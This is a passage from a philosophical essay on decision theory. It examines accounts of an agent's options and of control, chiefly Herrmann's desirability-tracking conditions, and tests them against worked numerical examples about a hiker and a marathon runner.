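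Suppose you find a bush of blueberries but are unsure whether they are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. You can eat a blueberry, but doing so should not be on your list of options, because its expected value does not reflect the danger of poison. Requiring you to be certain that you can do it would not solve the problem. If you have one berry of each kind and can't tell them apart, you may be certain that some available decision would lead you to eat the blueberry. Schwarz considers a stricter test on which a proposition is an option only if you could rationally become certain of it just by making a decision. "I eat the blueberry" and "I finish" both fail this test.

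### Trying as a shift in probability

Jeffrey also had an account of imperfect control, which he modelled on his theory of learning. In the simplest Bayesian account, learning something means becoming certain of it. Jeffrey allowed experience to shift the probabilities across a partition directly, as when a look at a grey sky raises your credence in rain without making you certain of anything. He described a probabilistic act as a similar shift that the agent produces by deciding. If the partition has two members, one good and one bad, he said that the agent tries to make the good one true. If the probability of the good one after the decision is very close to 1, he said that she believes it is in her power to make it true.

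This improves on his definition of an act because it treats power as the upper end of a scale. For the runner, trying to finish is a shift to the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in the second column of the table, and its value is −20, which is correct.

The result depends on choosing the right partition, though. A shift of this kind leaves the probabilities within each member of the partition unchanged. Suppose the runner is undecided and gives 0.5 to each decision, so that her credences are 0.35 for finishing, 0.15 for giving up on the road and 0.5 for taking the train. If we use the partition "I finish" and "I don't finish", the desirability of not finishing is

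(0.15 × (−300) + 0.5 × 0) / 0.65 ≈ −69.

Trying to finish would then be worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−69) ≈ 49, and she should run on. This is a mistake because most of the ways she might currently not finish involve a comfortable train, whereas not finishing after deciding to finish always involves the road. To choose the right partition, we must already know what her decision would change.

Schwarz asks a more basic question: where do the new probabilities come from? He imagines a robot that moves left with probability 0.8 when it sends a certain command to its motors. If it learns that the floor is likely to be slippery, the probability might drop to 0.5. Nobody could program all such probabilities into the robot in advance, so it has to learn what tends to follow the command in different conditions, which requires a way to represent the command. Jeffrey's account has a corresponding gap.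 He defines the new probability as the one a proposition would have if the agent decided to perform the act, so he explains trying in terms of deciding but doesn't explain deciding.

### Decisions as options

Perhaps, then, decisions are the options. Brian Hedden defended such a view in 2012, and several decision theorists had proposed similar ones before him. Schwarz gives a good argument for it. He is almost sure he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance he is paralysed. If "I raise my arms" were one of his options, it would probably have a higher expected value than keeping them down, simply because it rules out paralysis. But a wish not to be paralysed is no reason to raise one's arms. Deciding to raise them does not rule out paralysis, so it gains no such advantage. For the runner, "I decide to finish" likewise has the correct value, −20.

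Schwarz reports that Hedden discusses a view on which an agent can decide to do something just in case she does not believe that she would fail to do it if she decided to. This would make the ability to decide depend only on belief, as a reductive account needs. The runner could decide to finish as long as she had not come to believe that she would give up. Schwarz objects that a demon might be ready to strike you down as soon as you are about to decide to turn left, in which case you cannot decide to turn left, even if you have never heard of the demon. Hedden accepts this and holds that decision theory does not apply to such cases. The objection seems to me less damaging to an account of how an agent sees her options than to an account of what she can really do. But the view covers only when an agent can decide, so we would still need an account of what deciding is.

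Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make. He distinguishes decisions from tryings and outer actions. In his example, Mary secretly straps down Benny's arm and asks him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it, and his trying consists of his nerves firing and his muscles contracting, but the arm doesn't move. When a runner decides to finish, her trying is whatever her body does under the guidance of that decision, and finishing is the outer action, which may not follow.

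Suppose she is so tired that she is not sure she can even bring herself to decide to finish. The value of "I decide to finish" is then calculated only over the worlds in which she manages to decide, so Pollock's problem arises again, this time for the decision itself. For such cases, Mullen says that an option is a counterfactual, a claim about what would be true if something else were true, and no longer resembles an action.

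Mullen lets the agent's own perspective determine her options, which suits first-person naturalism. If what she thinks she can do differs from what she can do, he says she ought to do as much of the best option as she can. But her beliefs are now partly about the ability to decide, and a reductive account would have to explain what she believes when she believes that she can decide.

Schwarz doubts that ordinary descriptions of decisions are detailed enough. He borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and so chooses among thousands of slightly different positions. "I decide to shoot at the target" describes all of these choices. A description of the exact forces in his joints would distinguish them, but he doesn't know what those forces are. If we offered him a prize for deciding on one particular combination of forces, he would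 not be irrational for failing to win it. He might also be unsure exactly what he has decided.

### Schwarz's option propositions

Schwarz's solution is to add new elements to the domain of the agent's probability function, one element X\* for each inner state X that can control her behaviour. These elements are her options. When deliberation selects X\*, she becomes certain of it and a reliable mechanism produces X. X\* is more like a label. It does not describe X or anything else, and she learns its usual consequences from experience. The runner might have an element C\* for the state that makes her continue past the station. From earlier races she has learned to give finishing a probability of 0.7 conditional on C\*, and she can revise that number if her knee starts to hurt.

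This account covers the marksman, who can have thousands of labels without knowing anything about his joints. It also explains where Jeffrey's shifted probabilities come from, since they are the probabilities conditional on a label. But Schwarz has to restrict the theory to agents who can bring about every control state for which they have a label, and he worries that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they can't.

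The account is more naturalistic from an observer's point of view than from the agent's. To an observer, a control state is whatever plays a certain role between the agent's attitudes and her behaviour, and an engineer could point to one in a robot. But Schwarz calls the labels primitive and says that they are not genuine ways the world might be. In the runner's own picture of the world, her choice of C\* is therefore not an event like the pain in her knee, even though Richness requires her to have the same kinds of attitudes to both. The theorist also adds the list of labels, however well motivated, to the agent's credences and desires.

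### Joyce's Efficacy condition

James Joyce's analysis of control comes closer to what Herrmann wants. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions*, argues that an agent's beliefs about her own acts are essential to any plausible account of agency, and he uses the analysis to defend such beliefs against Isaac Levi. Let dA be the proposition that the agent's deliberation will end in a decision to do A. His condition, called Efficacy, is

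P(A\dA) = 1.

Efficacy requires an agent to be certain of A on the supposition that her deliberation is brought to end in a decision to do A. If she has several acts to choose from, each must meet this condition. For the runner, taking the train meets it, but finishing does not, because the causal probability of finishing given a decision to finish is 0.7. Efficacy therefore correctly excludes "I finish" from her options, though it does not account for the partial control she surely has over finishing. One could amend it to compare the probability of finishing under different decisions, 0.7 and 0.

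Efficacy also gives the right result for the hiker who doesn't know her door has jammed, because P is the agent's own probability function. She is certain that deciding to cross would lead to her crossing, so she sees crossing as up to her.

Joyce needs causal probability here because a decision can be a perfect sign of an act without causing it. A runner might believe that she decides to slow down only when she is exhausted, and that exhaustion slows her legs whatever she decides. Her credence that she will slow down, given that she decides to, is then 1. But if her credence that she is exhausted is 0.4, and she thinks nothing else would slow her, the causal probability of her slowing down if she decides to is only 0.4. If Joyce used conditional probability, he would wrongly count slowing down as under her control.

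This makes causal probability an extra ingredient. A common way to calculate it, called imaging, moves the probability of each world in which the decision is not made to the most similar worlds in which it is made. The agent's credences and desirabilities do not determine which worlds are most similar. But she needs causal beliefs about many things besides herself, such as whether rain makes the road slippery, so I would not count causal probability as an agent-level primitive. Still, an account that used it would no longer rest on credences and desires alone.

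The notion of a decision is harder to excuse. If we use Efficacy again to explain what makes dA itself up to the runner, we need a decision to decide, then a decision to make that decision, and so on. If we stop at dA, it is just an event that she expects to have certain effects. Her coach may have the same causal beliefs about each way the runner's deliberation could end, yet the coach does not control whether she finishes. The runner differs from the coach because the deliberation is hers and ends in a decision, and Efficacy takes both of these for granted.

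### What a reductive answer would need

A fully reductive answer would have to identify, without using "can", "try" or "decide", the partitions an agent takes herself to control. It would need to point to something in the hiker's credences and desires that is missing from her sister's, presumably in what the hiker expects to happen to her credences as she deliberates. It should allow degrees of control, so that the runner can have some control over finishing without being able to guarantee it. It would also have to distinguish an act that depends on deliberation from one that merely accompanies it, as slowing down accompanies the exhausted runner's decision. If credences and desires are to be enough, it would have to draw this distinction without causal probability.

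Herrmann at one point describes dA as the proposition that deliberation will end in a desire to do A, whereas Joyce describes it as ending in a decision to do A. This change alone would not make Efficacy reductive, because Efficacy would still contain a causal probability. But it suggests replacing the decision with a relation between what the agent wants and what she expects to happen. Herrmann's own definition of control, on which credence follows desirability, uses such a relation.

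## Control defined as credence that follows desirability

Herrmann starts from the idea that people deliberate about what they take to be up to them. If the hiker controls whether she crosses, anything she learns that makes crossing look worse should also make her less confident that she will cross. By contrast, learning that a storm would ruin her week need not make her less confident that one is coming. Herrmann's slogan is that probability tracks desirability wherever the agent takes herself to have control. He makes this precise with several conditions for different kinds of control.

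In his own example, the titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo and can ask the prophet Phoebe whether Artemis will join the fight. A version of the hiker's decision has the same structure, and we can assign numbers to it.

Suppose the hiker will ask the hut warden about the weather before she sets off. Her credence in a storm is 0.4. Half the time the warden answers truthfully, and half the time he says nothing, whatever the weather. She will stay if he says "storm" and cross if he says "no storm". She will also cross if he says nothing, because crossing is then worth 0.4 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100 = 20 and staying is worth 0. She knows all this, so she divides her credence among four kinds of world.

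| | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, the warden says so, she stays | 0.2 | 0 |
| Storm, the warden says nothing, she crosses | 0.2 | −100 |
| Clear, the warden says so, she crosses | 0.3 | 100 |
| Clear, the warden says nothing, she crosses | 0.3 | 100 |

Her credence that she will cross is 0.8, and the desirabilities of her two acts are

U(Cross) = (0.2 × (−100) + 0.6 × 100) / 0.8 = 50

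U(Stay) = 0.

Crossing has a desirability of 50 rather than 20 because it is good news about the weather. She never crosses after a warning, so the probability of a storm given that she crosses is only 0.25. In the worlds with a storm, crossing is worth −100 and staying is worth 0.

### Learning events

A storm comes in the first two rows of the table, but the hiker learns of it only in the first. So her credence that there will be a storm is 0.4, while her credence that she will learn of one is 0.2. Herrmann needs to distinguish the two events, so he adapts a device from Matthias Hild's *Auto-Epistemology and Updating* (1998). An evidence function assigns to each possible world, at each time, everything the agent learns in that world at that time. The learning event L(E) is the set of worlds to which the function assigns E, that is, the proposition that the agent receives E as her total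 evidence.

L(E) requires E to be the hiker's total evidence. If the warden says that a storm is coming and that the bridge is down, L(storm) is therefore false, even though she now knows that a storm is coming. Herrmann also assumes that whatever she learns is true, so L(E) implies E, but E does not imply L(E). L(E) must also belong to her algebra, so she has a credence in it, as richness requires, just as she has a credence in the storm.

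When the warden says nothing, the agent's evidence is the trivial proposition ⊤, which is true in every world. The event that the agent learns ⊤, written L(⊤), is not itself trivial, because it occurs only if the warden keeps quiet, and the agent's credence in that is 0.5.

The hiker can learn from her own reasoning as well as from an outside source such as the warden. If she is still working out in her head whether she has enough daylight to cross, the result of the calculation can be the evidence. Herrmann counts this as deliberation. In a full statement of the account, he would replace single learning events with sequences of them, since an agent may ask the warden, then look at the sky, then do a sum.

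The device leaves some difficulties about self-reference. In an online comment, Herrmann recommends Hild's construction for giving words like "today" a precise meaning in an agent's algebra, but acknowledges that puzzles might remain where no stable set of credences exists. An example is presumably the proposition that is true exactly if the hiker's credence in it is below one half.

### Complete control

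The first condition is for an agent who can simply make any member of a partition true. A partition A₁, A₂, … is strongly desirability tracking if for each member Aₙ there is a possible learning event L(Eₙ) such that

1. U(Aₙ | Eₙ) > U(Aₘ | Eₙ) for every other member Aₘ, and
2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) = 1.

There must also be no learning event L(E) for which the first clause holds of some member and the second does not. Here U(A | E) is the desirability of "A and E".

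The first clause requires that, for each member, some piece of evidence would make it the best. Herrmann requires this because an agent who would prefer crossing no matter what she learned would already be certain that she would cross, and would have nothing left to decide. The second clause requires that she become certain of a member once she receives the evidence that favours it. Herrmann assumes throughout that she expects to act rationally on what she learns.

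The first clause uses E and the second uses L(E) because an agent's acts can respond only to what she knows. In the second row of the table, a storm is coming and staying would be better, but the hiker crosses because nobody has told her about the storm. Her crossing doesn't show that she lacks control. But if the second clause required her to be certain of staying given a storm, she would fail it, because P(Stay | storm) is only 0.5.

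The additional requirement rules out partial matches between credence and desirability. Suppose the warden might also report wolves on the path. This would make staying better, but the hiker would set off anyway. Her credence would follow desirability when she heard about storms but not when she heard about wolves, so she would not have complete control over whether she crosses.

We can now test the partition of crossing and staying. For staying, the evidence is "storm". Both clauses hold, because given a storm, staying is worth 0 and crossing −100, and she is certain to stay if she learns that there will be a storm.

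"No storm" does not work as the evidence for crossing, though it is the obvious choice. In the table, she crosses in every world with clear weather, whether or not the warden speaks. "I stay and it is clear" therefore has credence 0, and propositions with credence 0 have no desirability, so clause 1 would have no second value to compare with 100.

This is why Herrmann lets the empty evidence ⊤ count. Given ⊤, the desirabilities are the ones she has now, 50 for crossing and 0 for staying, and if she learns nothing she is certain to cross. So crossing passes with ⊤ as its evidence. In general, the member that passes with ⊤ is the agent's default, the act she will perform unless she learns something against it. The remaining event, L(no storm), is not a counterexample because clause 1 never holds there, so the partition is strongly desirability tracking.

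The weather fails the same test. "Clear" has a desirability of 100 and "storm" has (0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100)) / 0.4 = −50, so clear weather is more desirable given ⊤. Yet if the warden says nothing, her credence in clear weather stays at 0.6. Nor could she learn anything that would make a storm more desirable than clear weather. No proposition in her algebra is more desirable than "I cross and the weather is clear", but it also fails the test, because in this story it is true in exactly the same worlds as "the weather is clear". This explains, using only her credences and desirabilities, why she can choose to cross but can't choose to cross in good weather.

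Clause 1 contains a strict inequality, whereas most decision theorists allow two acts to tie for best and say that the agent picks one somehow. Herrmann replies that the agent's deliberation makes no difference to which of two tied acts she performs, so he treats the pick as something that happens in the world, like the weather. If two paths over the pass are always equally good, the hiker does not control which path she takes, but she may control whether she takes one of them or stays. Many people will find this too strict, since few things are easier to control than a choice between two identical paths.

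### Partial control

Control often falls short of certainty, as it did for the marathon runner who might give up on the road. Jeffrey described trying as a shift in probability that the agent produces by deciding, and Herrmann wants to describe the same shift without mentioning a decision. He begins with partitions of two members, A and not-A. Such a partition is weakly desirability tracking if for each member Aₙ there is a learning event L(Eₙ), possibly with ⊤ as the evidence, such that

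1. Eₙ makes Aₙ more desirable than the other member, and
2. P(Aₙ | L(Eₙ)) > P(Aₙ | Eₙ).

Again, there must be no learning event for which the first clause holds and the second fails.

Two changes to the story show how this works. A mountain guide can now overrule the hiker's decision about whether to cross, and he does so one time in five, whatever the weather. The warden now warns of half the storms and otherwise says nothing. The hiker tries to stay if she hears a warning and otherwise tries to cross.

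Given that there is a storm, her credence that she will stay is 0.5, because half the time she hears a warning and stays with probability 0.8, and half the time she hears nothing and stays only if the guide overrules her, which has probability 0.2. Given that she learns of the storm, her credence that she will stay is 0.8. Her credence that she will cross is 0.68 initially and 0.8 if the warden says nothing. The desirabilities are about 41 for crossing and 0 for staying, so both members pass. She has some control, though she can't guarantee either result.

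A seemingly simpler test, which compares her credence after learning with her credence now, P(A), would give control to people who have none. In the first story, the hiker's sister in the valley shares her values and her credences about the weather. Suppose the sister has a radio that announces storms half of the time, independently of the warden. Her credence that the hiker will stay is 0.2. If the radio announces a storm, that credence rises to 0.5, as she hopes, since a storm makes staying better. But her credence conditional on a storm was already 0.5, so learning of the storm raises it no further, and she fails clause 2. For the hiker, who can ask the warden, the corresponding credence rises from 0.5 to 1.

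This difference between the sisters was missing from their credences about the weather and the crossing. They agree about how likely each kind of day is and how good it would be, but the hiker expects her own learning to affect whether she crosses, and her sister does not. The case would be harder if the sister could overhear the warden.

Comparing P(A | L(E)) with P(A | E) also lets the size of the hiker's influence vary. For instance, she might be able to resist the guide more firmly in a storm than in fog. Any agent who passes the strong condition also passes the weak one, because clause 1 requires every member to have some probability given E. P(Aₙ | E) is therefore below 1, so moving to 1 must increase the probability.

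### Holding the value of each act fixed

Jeffrey's shifts leave the probabilities within each member of the partition unchanged. This feature, which caused trouble for the runner, is called rigidity. In learning, it ensures that the agent's other credences change only because of the shift. Herrmann points out that *The Logic of Decision* contains no corresponding requirement for acts, though one seems natural. If the hiker influences the day only by making crossing more or less likely, then learning should leave the probabilities within "I cross" unchanged.

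The simplest requirement is that P(B | A and E) equals P(B | A and L(E)) for every proposition B. This is too strong, because B could be L(E) itself. In the first story, her credence that the warden says nothing is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 given that she crosses, but 1 given that she crosses and the warden says nothing.

Herrmann considers three weaker requirements:

- Conditional probabilities stay the same for all propositions except those about the agent's own state of mind. Hild used a condition of this sort.
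- The desirability of each act stays the same, so that U(A | E) = U(A | L(E)). This is value rigidity.
- Learning may make an act more desirable but never less, so that U(A | E) ≤ U(A | L(E)).

Suppose a storm warning would also prompt the hiker to bring in firewood. Staying is then better given that she has learned of the storm than given only that there is one. Value rigidity therefore fails, even though she has just as much control over crossing as before. Hild's kind of condition also fails, because learning of the storm now affects whether she brings in firewood. Only the last requirement allows for information that is useful again later.

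He doesn't pick one requirement, because he treats each as a test for something different. Adding value rigidity to the weak condition gives what he calls surgical weak tracking. An agent who passes it sees herself as improving things only by changing the probabilities of A and not-A. If she passes the weak condition but not value rigidity, he infers that either her deliberation concerns more than this partition, or her learning is correlated, other than through her deliberation, with something else she cares about.

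The original hiker is a counterexample to this inference. Staying is worth 0 in all of her stories, and the desirability of crossing is as follows.

| | U(Cross) | U(Cross), given that the warden says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The warden answers half the time | 50 | 20 |
| The warden only warns of storms | 50 | 50 |
| The warden only warns, and the guide has the last word | 41 | 50 |

Value rigidity holds in the second story and fails in the first, where even the last of the three requirements fails. Yet the hiker has complete control over crossing in both. In the first story the warden's silence does her no harm and is no evidence about the weather, and she is not considering any other decision. The figure falls from 50 to 20 because 50 is an average over all the worlds in which she crosses, including those in which the warden has told her that the sky will be clear. Among the worlds in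 which she crosses, silence goes with storms only because she stays whenever the warden warns her, and staying is the result of her own deliberation. So value rigidity may fail merely because she might have learned something else.

### Partitions with more than two members

With two members, the worse one loses whatever probability the better one gains. With three, the agent can end up worse off even if the best member gains probability. Suppose that the hiker has a third possibility, a short cut over a glacier full of crevasses, and that some evidence E would have the following effects.

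| | Value given E | Probability given E | Probability given that she learns E |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the path | 100 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| She stays | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| She takes the glacier | −500 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Learning E makes the path, which is the best option, more likely, but it also makes the glacier more likely and staying less likely. Her expected value falls from 0.5 × 100 + 0.05 × (−500) = 25 given E to 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × (−500) = −40 given that she learns E, so we would not describe this as a rational agent exercising control.

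Herrmann's weak condition for larger partitions therefore has a third clause. When the agent learns Eₙ, the probability of the best member must still rise, and the third clause adds that no other member's probability may rise. The hiker with the glacier fails the third clause because the probability of the glacier rises from 0.05 to 0.2.

If the values of the members stay fixed, the new clause guarantees an improvement. Call the best member A₁. All the probability that A₁ gains comes from members worse than A₁, and no probability moves anywhere else, so the agent's expected value rises by the sum, over the other members Aₘ, of

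(P(Aₘ | E) − P(Aₘ | L(E))) × (U(A₁ | E) − U(Aₘ | E)).

Neither factor is ever negative, and both are positive for at least one member. The guarantee requires value rigidity for every member. Herrmann's informal discussion includes this requirement, but his formal surgical condition fixes only the value of the best member, so an agent could satisfy it even if learning made her other options much worse. The third clause is also stricter than the argument needs, because it forbids a shift from the glacier to both of the other options.

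### Control without a partition

The conditions so far match increasingly general kinds of learning. Complete control corresponds to becoming certain of a proposition, and partial control to Jeffrey's shifts. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a still more general kind, blackbox learning, in which an agent can list the credences she might end up with but cannot say what evidence would lead to them. Herrmann looks for a matching kind of control. The hiker might find that her days go better after an evening spent thinking about them, without being able to say which of her acts the thinking affects.

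His condition, blackbox desirability promoting, applies to a whole learning experience and does not mention a partition. For every proposition E that the agent might learn from the experience, it requires

U(L(E)) > U(E).

She must expect the worlds in which she learns E to be better, on average, than the worlds in which E is true. Herrmann admits that this is not enough for control, because an agent who simply enjoys knowing things would also satisfy it. But he claims that every agent who satisfies one of the earlier conditions satisfies this one too. The hiker with the original warden satisfies the strongest of those earlier conditions, and the figures for that case are below.

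| What she learns | U(L(E)) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0 | −50 |
| No storm | 100 | 100 |
| Nothing | 20 | 40 |

Only the first row satisfies the condition, so the claim is false as it stands. Learning that there will be no storm is no better than there being no storm, because she would have crossed anyway. A silent warden is worse than her average prospect, which is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 40.

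The cause is the same as with value rigidity. U(E) is an average over everything she might learn when E is true, and when E is ⊤, this includes cases where she learns something useful. The more useful the warden's answers are, the worse his silence is by comparison. In this example, leaving out ⊤ and allowing U(L(E)) to equal U(E) would fix the problem. It is less clear whether this works for every agent who satisfies the earlier conditions, since an agent could have control over an act and still lose something by learning, for example if the warden charged for his forecasts.

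No journal version of the account or published reply to it had turned up by October 2026. The later *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions control only in a footnote, which reports Herrmann's view that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory needs something more to represent how an agent comes to see herself as controlling something. The footnote does not set out the tracking conditions.

### Reflection as a model

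Herrmann models his strategy on the principle of reflection. If we take the "should" out of the principle, it becomes a description that may or may not fit an agent: her present credence equals the one she expects to have later. It fits the hiker before she speaks to the warden. Her credence in a storm will go to 1 with probability 0.2, go to 0 with probability 0.3 and stay at 0.4 with probability 0.5, so the credence she expects to have is

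0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4,

which is her present credence. Now suppose she knows that lying awake in the dark always makes her fear the worst, and she expects her credence in a storm to be 0.7 by midnight. Reflection fails, and rightly so, because she does not think that the dark will teach her anything about the weather.

The principle can therefore serve as a test of whether an agent regards an expected change in her credences as rational learning. Simon Huttegger, who chaired Herrmann's dissertation committee, defends this use in *In Defense of Reflection* (2013), calling violations of reflection "diagnostic of epistemic irrationality". An agent who thinks she will learn rationally satisfies reflection, but an agent can also satisfy it by accident. The hiker might expect a bad night to raise her credence in a storm to 0.5 or lower it to 0.3, with equal probability and for no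 good reason. She would still satisfy reflection, because the average is her current credence of 0.4.

A stricter form of reflection rules out this case. It requires a hiker's present credence in a storm, on the supposition that her later credence will be r, to equal r. For the hiker who expects a bad night, that conditional credence is 0.4 whether r is 0.3 or 0.5. The stricter form is the one that applies to blackbox learning.

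Herrmann wants his conditions to work in the same way for control. If a partition fails the appropriate condition, we may conclude that the agent does not see herself as having that kind of control over it. He calls it an important open question whether passing is also enough for her to see herself as having control, and in the rest of the dissertation he reasons as if it were. The comparison with reflection supports only the inference from failure. An agent's credences could follow her desires by coincidence, just as her expected future credences can match her current ones by coincidence. For control, however, he has no stricter condition to use instead, though he discusses some possible additions.

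### Why no single world contains control

The second model is Skyrms's treatment of chance, which he developed from de Finetti's theorem. De Finetti and Skyrms locate chance in the pattern of a person's uncertainty. More familiar reductions identify chance with a property the world has whether or not anyone has beliefs about it, such as the frequency of heads in a long run of tosses.

Suppose someone's credences about two tosses of a bent coin are 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each mixed order. Her credence in heads on the second toss is 1/2, but on learning that the first toss landed heads she raises it to (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Someone who thought that the coin had a fixed chance of heads, and that all values of this chance from 0 to 1 were equally likely, would have the same credences. Yet each possible world contains only a sequence of results, such as "heads, then tails".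 The unknown chance comes from how she spreads her credence over all these sequences, so we can't find it by inspecting any one of them.

Herrmann thinks that we can identify control only by comparing possible worlds. In the last row of the hiker's first table, the weather is clear, the warden says nothing and the hiker crosses. That world contains one act and no alternative to it, and nothing in the row marks the crossing as up to her and the clear sky as a circumstance. We see the difference when we compare the row with the others, because her crossing varies with what she learns, in the direction of what she wants, and the weather does not.

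Herrmann thinks naturalism requires this, and that it is not just a by-product of his definitions. An agent who sees her acts as part of the world cannot think that several acts were genuinely available to her at any one world. He accepts that someone might try to build a theory that permits this, but he doubts that it could satisfy austerity.

So the same event can be under an agent's control relative to one set of credences but not another. The hiker and her sister may be in the same world, the one in the last row, but only the hiker takes the crossing to be up to her. A hiker who had no warden to ask and expected to learn nothing more would assign her credence differently from both of them and would fail the test, even if she made the same crossing in the same weather.

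The parallel with chance is looser in one respect. De Finetti's theorem shows that we can drop chance without losing anything from a person's predictions. Herrmann has no corresponding theorem showing that anyone whose credences follow her desires has exactly the same credences as someone who believes in a power of choice. His case for dropping that power rests on how well the conditions classify particular examples.

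## Controlling agents whom the definition leaves out

Herrmann is confident that an agent who sees herself as having complete control over a partition will pass the strong tracking test. A rational agent who controls what she does, and knows it, but fails the test would refute this claim. Changing a few numbers in the hiker's story produces such agents. The counterexamples below are unpublished, but they come from applying his conditions exactly as printed, and readers can check them by hand.

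### A more pessimistic hiker

Suppose the hiker's credence in a storm is 0.6, not 0.4, and the rest of her first story is unchanged, including the warden who answers half the time. If he says nothing, the expected value of crossing is 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, so now she stays. She crosses only if he tells her that there will be no storm.

| | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, the warden says so, she stays | 0.3 | 0 |
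| Storm, the warden says nothing, she stays | 0.3 | 0 |
| Clear, the warden says so, she crosses | 0.2 | 100 |
| Clear, the warden says nothing, she stays | 0.2 | 0 |

She crosses only in the third row, so U(Cross) = 100 and U(Stay) = 0. Crossing is therefore the more desirable act given the empty evidence ⊤, and the strong condition requires her to be certain that she will cross if she learns nothing. She fails this condition because she is certain that she will stay in that case, so P(Cross | L(⊤)) = 0.

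Staying also fails, because no evidence makes it the more desirable act. "Storm" should make it more desirable than crossing, but she never crosses in a storm, so "I cross and it storms" has credence 0 and its desirability is undefined. The weak condition doesn't help her either, because it requires that learning nothing make crossing more likely, and learning nothing lowers her credence in crossing from 0.2 to 0.

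Yet she has as much control as before. She does what is best given whatever she learns, and she knows this. She even fits Herrmann's informal description of someone deliberating, since she is uncertain what she will do only because she may still learn something that would settle it.

This hiker crosses only on good news, so her crossing is a perfect sign of clear weather and has a desirability of 100. But that gives her no reason to cross when the warden is silent. Herrmann says that Hyperion will fight if the prophet ignores him because fighting is "preferred under the agent's prior". This inference is unsafe whenever an agent's act depends on what she might learn. The more optimistic hiker avoided the problem because the act she reserved for certain news was staying, which is worth 0 in any weather.

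### A warden who always answers

Now suppose the warden always tells the hiker whether a storm is coming, and she is certain that he will. This gives her better information than before and no less control. But a storm then comes in exactly the worlds where she learns of one, so "storm" and L(storm) are the same proposition. The same is true of clear weather.

She always stays in a storm and always crosses in clear weather. Given either piece of evidence, the act she rejects has credence 0, so the desirabilities of the two acts can't be compared. The empty evidence can't be used instead, because she is certain to learn something. She therefore fails the strong condition whatever her credence in a storm.

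Suppose we bring back the guide who overrules her one time in five. Now she sometimes crosses in a storm, and all the desirabilities are defined. But she still fails the weak condition, which requires P(Stay | L(storm)) to be greater than P(Stay | storm). Both are 0.8, because L(storm) and storm are the same event.

Oddly, the result depends on whether the warden always answers. If he answered 99% of the time, the hiker with a credence of 0.4 in a storm and no guide would pass both tests. Her credence that she will stay would rise from 0.99 given a storm to 1 given that she learns of it. With the warden who answers half the time, it rises from 0.5 to 1. The size of this increase was supposed to measure her influence, but in these cases it measures only how likely she was to miss the information.

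The same problem arises for a more realistic hiker, who isn't certain of hearing about every storm, if she notices what she has learned. When the warden says "storm", she presumably learns both that he said so and that a storm is coming. When he says nothing, she presumably notices his silence. Her total evidence is then that he says "storm", that he says "no storm", or that he says nothing, and each of these propositions is true exactly when she learns it.

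If an agent's total evidence always includes the fact that she has received it, E and L(E) coincide. P(A | L(E)) can then never exceed P(A | E), so no partition meets the weak condition. No partition meets the strong one either, since being certain of an act given L(E) means that its rivals have no desirability given E. Herrmann's conditions can therefore hold only for agents who sometimes fail to notice what they have learned, or fail to notice that they have learned nothing. Real people are often like this, but Herrmann was trying to describe an ideal reasoner who thinks about herself.

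### Silence and the blackbox condition

The hiker with a credence of 0.4 met the strong condition but failed blackbox desirability promoting, which requires U(L(E)) to exceed U(E). Silence was worth 20 to her, and her average prospect was 40.

Her failure generalises to other agents who might receive useful information. Suppose an agent may or may not receive free information, and receiving none tells her nothing about the world. If she receives none, her expected value is that of acting on what she already believes. Free information never lowers the expected value of a rational agent's decision, and useful information raises it. Her average expected value across both cases is therefore higher than her expected value without the information, so she must fail the definition. For the more pessimistic hiker, the expected value is 0 without the information and 20 on average.

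An agent can pass if silence is good news, as when the warden only warns of storms. If the warden always answers, the agent fails for a different reason: L(E) and E are the same proposition, so they are equally desirable.

### Which credences should we use?

Bolker's theorem allows many probability functions to represent the same preferences, and Herrmann assumes that something picks out one of them. In a footnote, he leaves the question of how far his account needs this assumption for future work, but we can answer part of it here.

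When we change the representation, the new credence in a proposition A is

P′(A) = P(A) × (cU(A) + d),

where cU(A) + d is positive for every proposition in the algebra. The new desirabilities put all propositions in the same order as the old ones.

The strong tracking test gives the same result for every permissible choice of P. Its first clause concerns only whether "A and E" is more desirable than its rivals given E, which depends on the order. Its second clause concerns whether the agent is certain of A given L(E). She is certain exactly when "not A, and L(E)" has credence 0, and multiplying a credence by a positive number doesn't change whether it is 0. Anyone who knows the agent's preferences among the propositions she thinks possible can therefore apply the test.

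The weak condition compares two probabilities that are usually between 0 and 1. To see what happens to them, it helps to use odds. The odds of A given X are P(A | X) divided by P(not-A | X), and the change of representation multiplies them by

(cU(A and X) + d) / (cU(not-A and X) + d).

Here X stands first for E and then for L(E). If value rigidity holds for both members of the partition, learning E leaves A and not-A as desirable as they were given E. The multiplier is then the same in both cases, so the higher odds remain higher and the weak test gives the same result. Herrmann's surgical condition does not guarantee this, because it fixes the value only of the member that the evidence favours.

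The result can change if learning is useful in some other way. Suppose the hiker's credence in a storm is 0.4, and the warden warns of half the storms and otherwise says nothing. The guide is now so stubborn that the hiker gets her way only 55% of the time. After a warning, the hiker also brings in firewood, which makes staying worth 80 instead of 0. She passes the weak test on her original credences. Silence raises her credence in crossing from 0.53 to 0.55. Given a storm, a warning raises her credence in staying from 0.5 to 0.55.

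One permissible change makes each new credence proportional to the old one multiplied by 125 − U, provided nothing in her algebra has a desirability of 125 or more. It affects the worlds with a storm as follows.

| | Old credence | U | 125 − U | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warned, she stays | 0.11 | 80 | 45 | 4.95 |
| Warned, she crosses | 0.09 | −100 | 225 | 20.25 |
| Not warned, she stays | 0.09 | 0 | 125 | 11.25 |
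| Not warned, she crosses | 0.11 | −100 | 225 | 24.75 |

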